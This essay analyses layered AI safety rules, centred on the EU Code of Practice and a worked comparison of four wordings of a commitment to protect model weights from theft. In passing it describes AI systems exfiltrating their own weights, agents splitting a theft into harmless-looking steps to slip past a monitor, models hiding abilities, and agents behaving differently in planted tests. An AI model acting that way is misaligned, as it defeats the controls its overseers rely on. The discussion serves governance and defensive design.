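The EU already has layered rules for frontier AI. The AI Act sets legal duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting them. A company that follows the code has good grounds for claiming that it complies with the Act. But according to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it is a weaker form of acceptable solution than the swimming pool's chlorine level.

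The code's security rules pair objectives with methods. For example, the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for developers to track every copy of an unreleased model's weights in a secure internal registry. It also calls for them to encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security to prevent unauthorised access in storage and transport. A developer may use a different method if it achieves the same objective, but must justify it in its model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules.

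An opening passage of the code also says that if a developer can show another approach is at least as safe and more efficient, that approach is an advance that deserves consideration for wider use. An exception that works for one company could therefore become a listed method for everyone. The code also partly addresses the complaint by Montgomery and colleagues that equivalence clauses leave firms uncertain, because developers don't have to wait for approval before they try something new. But this also means the AI Office may not see a weak alternative until the model is about to go on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the office allows a delay.

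The code provides for several changes that have caused trouble for other rules. A developer must update its report if further training, new tools or more computing during use materially changes what a model can do. It must also tell the AI Office about developments that affect how well safeguards work, such as a model's reasoning becoming less readable. The code treats a model stealing its own weights as a kind of insider threat.

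Its main weakness is that each developer writes its own security goal, which is the part that should stay fixed. The goal specifies which attackers the developer will defend against. It has to cover insiders and outside groups without state backing, but the developer decides how capable an attacker to prepare for. A company could use every listed method, or a good substitute for each, and still set its goal too low.

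The code requires developers to reassess their frameworks at least once a year. The independent experts who led the drafting also asked the Commission to update the chapter itself regularly, such as every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. If a method fits for only nine months, as in the repair-time calculation, developers would need the equivalence clause until the next update.

### One commitment written four ways

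The company promises below are invented for illustration, and their scores are judgments. Each version is meant to protect model weights from theft.

| Kind | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive standard | For any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, we will encrypt the weights, have two employees approve every copy, and have a monitor read the written reasoning of every AI agent that can reach the servers holding them. |
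| Performance-based standard | Before we release a model that meets our threshold for dangerous ability, ten expert attackers will spend a month trying to steal its weights, and must fail. |
| Management requirement | Every year we will assess how someone could steal our models' weights, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan, and have an auditor confirm that we did. |
| Layered text | Goal: no unauthorised person or AI system can take the weights of a model that meets our threshold for dangerous ability. Methods: encryption, approvals and monitoring as in the prescriptive version, plus the attackers' test every six months. We may replace a method if outside reviewers agree that the new one protects the weights at least as well. The reviewers will examine the list every six months. |

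Developers then produce more capable models without larger training runs, and models stop writing reasoning that people can read. The company updates its models continuously instead of releasing new versions, and it puts thousands of AI agents to work on its own systems.

Each cell in the next table shows, in order, whether the commitment still applies, whether it still tracks the danger of theft, and whether an inspector with access to the company's records can still check it. The layered text has two sets of scores, one with its original list and one after the reviewers have updated it. The scores in the last column are based on the company publishing every version of its policy.

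| Wording | More capability, no larger runs | Unreadable reasoning | Continuous updates | Many internal agents | Can the company weaken it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | No, no, yes | Partly, partly, yes | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, partly, yes | Hardly |
| Performance-based | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, partly | Partly, yes, yes | No, no, yes | Somewhat, by hiring weaker attackers |
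| Management | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, partly, yes | Easily, by writing a weaker plan |
| Layered, original list | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, partly, yes | Yes, partly, yes | Only if reviewers accept a weaker method |
| Layered, updated list | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, partly | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, partly | Only if reviewers accept a weaker method |

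The prescriptive version fails most clearly when a dangerous model takes only 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, because none of its controls apply. Continuous updates are a less clear case. If the company sends new weights to 500 servers every hour, two employees have to approve 12,000 copies a day, or about one every seven seconds. They could keep the promise only by approving copies without looking at them. With thousands of agents, the monitor can still read each one's reasoning, but it may miss a theft that the agents have divided into small, harmless-looking steps.

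The performance-based version still works well after the first change because it depends on what a model can do. Unreadable reasoning doesn't affect the attackers, but it makes it harder to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, and so whether it meets the threshold. Continuous updates have a limited effect because the attackers test the company's security, so their result remains useful when the weights change. But a model might cross the threshold through an update months after its release, and the promise requires a test only before release.

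This version works much less well for internal agents. The company might use a model on its own systems for months before releasing it, or never release it. Even if the test took place, ten people trying to break in would reveal little about what thousands of agents already inside could take.

The management requirement applies in every case, but it reflects the danger only as well as the company's own assessment does. A plan would satisfy it whether the plan set strict limits on agents or never mentioned them.

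If a "yes" counts as one point and a "partly" as half a point, the prescriptive version scores 8 out of 12, the performance-based version 9, and the management requirement 10. The layered text scores 10.5 with its original list and 11 with the new one. These totals don't measure safety. The management requirement scores higher than the performance-based standard largely because it requires so little.

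Much of the difference also comes from the conditions that trigger each promise. The prescriptive version's score would rise to 10 if it used the ability threshold instead of a compute threshold, and so would the performance-based version's if it said "before we use" instead of "before we release". Changing a few words in the trigger can matter as much as choosing the kind of standard.

The layered text's original methods age as badly as the prescriptive version's, since most of them are the same, but the reviewers can replace them while the goal stays in force. For continuous updates, they might approve software that sends weights only to registered servers. If reasoning becomes unreadable, they might accept a monitor that watches what agents do, and plant attempted thefts to see how many it catches. The cells for agents and for unreadable reasoning still end in "partly" because agents may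 behave differently in a planted test, and nobody has much experience of testing thousands of them together.

### Weakening in the easy layer

One objection to separating fixed goals from replaceable methods is that any weakening will happen in the methods, because they are easy to change. A company that wants to spend less on security will keep its stated goal of keeping thieves out, but propose a cheaper method and call it equivalent. The public may not notice, because the goal hasn't changed. England's fire rules had the same weakness, since their goal was sound but the guidance on how to meet it was dangerous.

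The objection is serious because the people who would gain most from cheaper methods are often the ones who understand them. Manufacturers sit on the ASTM committee that writes methods for small aircraft, and the committee would struggle to write good methods without them. Supporters of layering have three replies.

One option is to require outside approval. FAA (2025) accepted ASTM's main standard for that year only with changes, and the agency's list marks many clauses as "not accepted". But this power to refuse also caused the long delay between 2018 and 2020. A drafter could reduce the delay by letting a company add a safeguard immediately and tell the reviewers afterwards, while requiring prior approval to remove or replace one. A company swapping one safeguard for another would have to run both until the reviewers decided. Running both costs money, so the company would have a reason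 to send the reviewers good evidence quickly.

Published comparisons of old and new versions would help outsiders judge changes to a framework. The European code requires developers to keep a changelog explaining how and why they altered their frameworks, and to give the AI Office each new version within five business days. Anthropic's changelog left out its footnote on competitors, however, and a marked-up copy of the full text is safer because a changelog can omit something important.

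To find out whether protection has changed, the company would have to run the old and new methods against the same attacks, because comparing the wording doesn't show this. If the old monitor catches 95 of 100 planted thefts and the new one catches 88, the new one looks worse, but with so few attempts the gap could plausibly be luck. Several hundred attempts would give a much clearer answer. The company could publish the totals without describing the attacks, since the descriptions might help a thief.

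The remaining reply is to forbid any change that lowers protection, as ARI proposes for federal standards. But if reviewers ignore a 2 percent loss each time, ten replacements in a row could reduce protection to about 82 percent of the original (0.98<sup>10</sup>). They should therefore compare each new method's protection with the original level, not with that of the method it replaces.

The European code lets a developer skip some checks if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. A model that skipped part of the assessment can't become the reference for the next one, which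 limits how far standards can drift.

An absolute bar on lowering protection would also preserve mistakes. When American officials reviewed their air pollution limits, they relaxed some and tightened others, and an AI safeguard may likewise turn out to be useless or needlessly expensive. Reviewers need a way to remove such a safeguard, perhaps by publishing their evidence and giving critics time to respond. A developer that can never lower its level of protection has a strong reason to start with a low one, so someone else should set the starting level.
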